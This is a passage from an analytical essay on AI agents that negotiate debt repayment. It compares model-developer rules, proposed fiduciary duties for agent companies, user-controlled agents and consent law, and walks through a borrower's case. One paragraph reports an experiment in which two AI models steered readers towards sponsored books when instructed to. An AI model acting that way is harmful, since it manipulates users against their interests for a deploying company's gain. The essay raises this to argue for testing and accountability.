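An institution that builds its agent on another company's model has to accept that company's rules. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, operators, the businesses that deploy the model, may restrict what Claude does, for instance by limiting it to questions about repayment. They may not use it as a tool against the basic interests of users, the people talking to it.

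Some protections apply by default whatever the operator instructs. Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests through false urgency, threats or appeals to emotion. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or help with unauthorised data collection. It should tell users when it cannot help them, so they can seek help elsewhere. If Claude negotiates for one person against another, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

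OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the *Model Spec* (2025). Under the October 2025 version, models follow the instructions of developers and users except in specific categories, such as some harmful requests. An earlier version barred developers from presenting the AI as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. That summary does not specify how a model should respond if a developer tells it to pressure customers.

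Such rules control what a model says better than what an institution does. If the lender tells the model that Mara's account goes to collections tonight, the model usually has no way to check. Anthropic wants Claude to give operators the benefit of the doubt when an instruction has a plausible business reason, but less so the more harm the instruction could do. And if the lender created the urgency by moving Mara's date forward, the model tells her nothing false when it reports the new date.

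Models also don't always behave as their developer's principles might suggest. In the e-book experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both steered readers towards sponsored books when instructed to. An assessor should therefore test the agent the institution has deployed, with the same instructions.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose making the companies behind consumer agents fiduciaries, meaning that the law would require them to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. The duty would start in regulated fields such as health care and finance. A company would have to:

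- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent;
- keep the agent from steering users towards its own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine their interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- get her active consent before certain high-stakes actions.

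Smith and colleagues argue that disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough, because disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. They do not expect private lawsuits to enforce the duty well, because users rarely notice that an agent has steered them and usually lose too little to sue. So they also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the Commission and would ban agents from benefiting at their users' expense. The bill was still a discussion draft in August.

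The proposed duty would not cover the agent that messaged Mara, because that agent acts for the lender. It could cover a budgeting app she had asked to arrange a loan. The app could not then ignore the credit union and sign her up to a $180 plan to earn a commission from the lender. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* also calls for fiduciary duties on agents that do the work of human agents. The institute wants users to understand when an agent works for a corporation instead.

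*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper, raises two difficulties. First, several companies may shape one agent's behaviour, including the model's developer and the business that builds the app, so its loyalty is divided. Complete loyalty to the user would be undesirable anyway, because the agent would then help the user commit fraud. Second, companies can narrow fiduciary duties in their terms of service. Courts generally allow this if the client consents, but people accept such terms without any real power to bargain.

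The problem with terms of service is more serious. If people could waive the duty by clicking "I agree", it would fail in just the situations that make it necessary. Legislators can prevent this by making a duty impossible to waive. California, for example, requires talent agencies to hold a licence and forbids them to split fees with employers. Smith and colleagues want Congress to create the duty by statute, and that statute could also forbid waivers. But their rule on data still lets companies ask for consent to other uses, and someone would have to check whether users could safely refuse.

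### Agents that work for the customer

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that people should have agents they control. An "agent advocate" would run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud and represent only that user. Mara's agent could point out the arbitration clause, ask the lender for more time and apply to the credit union for her. This would make refusing easier because she could find and use alternatives more quickly, although the credit union's approval would still take five days.

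Cost is an obstacle. Large platforms have the money, data and engineers to offer convenient agents, which many people may prefer. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want governments to widen access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

Conflicts of interest could also return. A company that sells advocates could start taking commissions from lenders. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the same profit incentives apply, and that nobody has fully solved the technical problem of making an agent loyal. They propose credentials that certify an agent's duties to its user, and independent clearing houses that monitor transactions for collusion and fraud. They argue that even a partial shift towards user-controlled agents would be better than leaving agents under platforms' control.

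Unequal agent quality is harder to address. In Project Deal, people with stronger agents got better prices, and those with weaker ones did not seem to notice. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to negotiate only with agents of equal ability. That might work for someone selling a bicycle, who can wait for another buyer. But Mara can't avoid the company that holds her loan, so she would need an advocate as good as the lender's agent, and people in debt are the least able to pay for one.

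### When a person's own agent clicks "I agree"

Suppose Mara's own agent accepts the plan while she is asleep. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) argues that under European law only a person can consent, because software has no legal personality. The agent is a means of expressing Mara's will, and its click binds her only if the agent stayed within the authority she gave it. If she had told it to accept no fee above $150, the $180 plan would generally not bind her. She might also have a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

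The exception is apparent authority, which protects a lender that reasonably believed the agent could accept. It could cover many cases because, as Smith and colleagues point out, agents now often log in with their users' credentials, so the other side cannot tell the agent from the user or see what limits the user has set. Rida describes a partial solution, the European Union's digital identity wallet, which could carry a certificate stating that an agent may spend up to €100 on its user's behalf. A lender that could have checked such a certificate but didn't would find it harder to claim that its belief was reasonable.

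A spending limit does not determine which other terms the agent may accept. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, and Mara's instruction to "sort out my debt" is not specific or informed consent to share her bank records. The agent should ask her before it shares her data or gives up her right to go to court.

The ordinary grounds for invalid consent, such as mistake, fraud and duress, still apply. A claim of duress shouldn't fail just because an agent cannot be frightened. Courts look mainly at the threat and the alternatives, and Mara would suffer the consequences of a refusal whether she or her agent gave the answer.

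Asking Mara to approve the deal the next morning would not necessarily fix a defect in it. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers could use such approvals to present a harmful result as the user's own decision. If the lender would send her debt to collections for withholding approval, she is under the same pressure as if it had asked her directly.

### Mara's message, rewritten

Suppose the lender normally waits a month before it uses collectors. When Mara is two weeks late, its agent could send her this:

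> I am an AI agent for your lender, which has told me to offer repayment plans to people who are late. You owe $900. You can spread it over six months for a $180 fee, and you can still take any dispute to court. The offer is open for two weeks. If you say no or don't reply, nothing changes today. If you still owe the money in two weeks and have no plan, we will add a $60 late fee and send your account to collectors, as we do with every account that is a month late. This damages the credit records of about 80% of borrowers in your position. Another lender may charge you less, and an independent debt adviser can help you compare. You can reply PLAN, NO or PERSON. If you choose the plan, we will ask you to confirm it in three days. You can cancel free of charge for 14 days, and if you do, we will wait at least another week before sending your account to collectors.

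After Mara had answered, the AI system could send a separate message asking to read her transactions to help set affordable instalments. In the same message, it could promise her the same plan at the same fee if she said no.

On these figures, Mara should probably turn the plan down and borrow from the credit union for $120. The lender would lose some borrowers this way, including many who would have accepted only because of the false or artificial deadline. It could win some back by lowering its fee. Others would still accept at $180, perhaps because nobody else would lend to them, and the lender could show that it had not hurried or misled them.

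### Repairing the original agreement

Now suppose the lender sent the original message, and an audit three months later finds that it had moved Mara's date forward to hurry her. She has paid three of six instalments of $180, which makes $540, including $90 of the fee. A court could cancel the plan for duress or refuse to enforce its unfair terms, but the lender doesn't have to wait for her to sue. It should stop sending the message, stop reading her transactions, and then:

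1. **Notify her.** The lender should tell Mara plainly that it usually waits a month, that it brought her date forward, and that she may have accepted because of this. A notice about "improvements to our process" would leave her none the wiser.
2. **Reopen the choice.** She should be able to keep the plan or leave it, with at least the two weeks she would originally have had to arrange another loan. If the credit union will no longer lend to her, the lender should match its $120 price. The arbitration clause should go either way.
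3. **Refund her.** If Mara stays, the lender should cut the total fee from $180 to $120. If she leaves, it should count the $90 she has paid in fees towards her debt, so that she owes $360.
4. **Delete the data.** This includes her transactions, any copies the lender passed on and any scores it calculated from them. If it trained a model on her records, deleting them will not remove what the model learned, so the lender should retrain the model or stop using it.
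5. **Review similar cases.** The lender should search its records for every borrower whose date it moved, including those who never complained.

If Mara doesn't reply, the lender should keep her repayment schedule, since ending it could leave her with a debt she can't pay at once. It should still lower the fee and delete the data, because her silence is not fresh consent to the current fee or to the lender keeping her data. It also shouldn't make the refund depend on her giving up legal claims, which is what Pakistan International Airlines demanded of Times Travel.

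The review must also include people who refused. Suppose the lender moved the dates of 1,000 borrowers in Mara's position. 700 accepted the plan, and 300 refused and went to collections early. Those who accepted each paid $60 more than the credit union would have charged, or $42,000 in total. Those who refused lost an average of $180 more than if the lender had left them alone, or $54,000. A lender that reviewed only its agreements would miss more than half the harm. The lender should also take back the debts of those who refused from the collectors, refund their late fees and ask the credit agencies to correct their records.

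The lender should find out who or what moved the dates before it turns the agent back on. If the lender still rewards its staff and its model only for acceptances, a new version of the message will probably bring back the same pressure.
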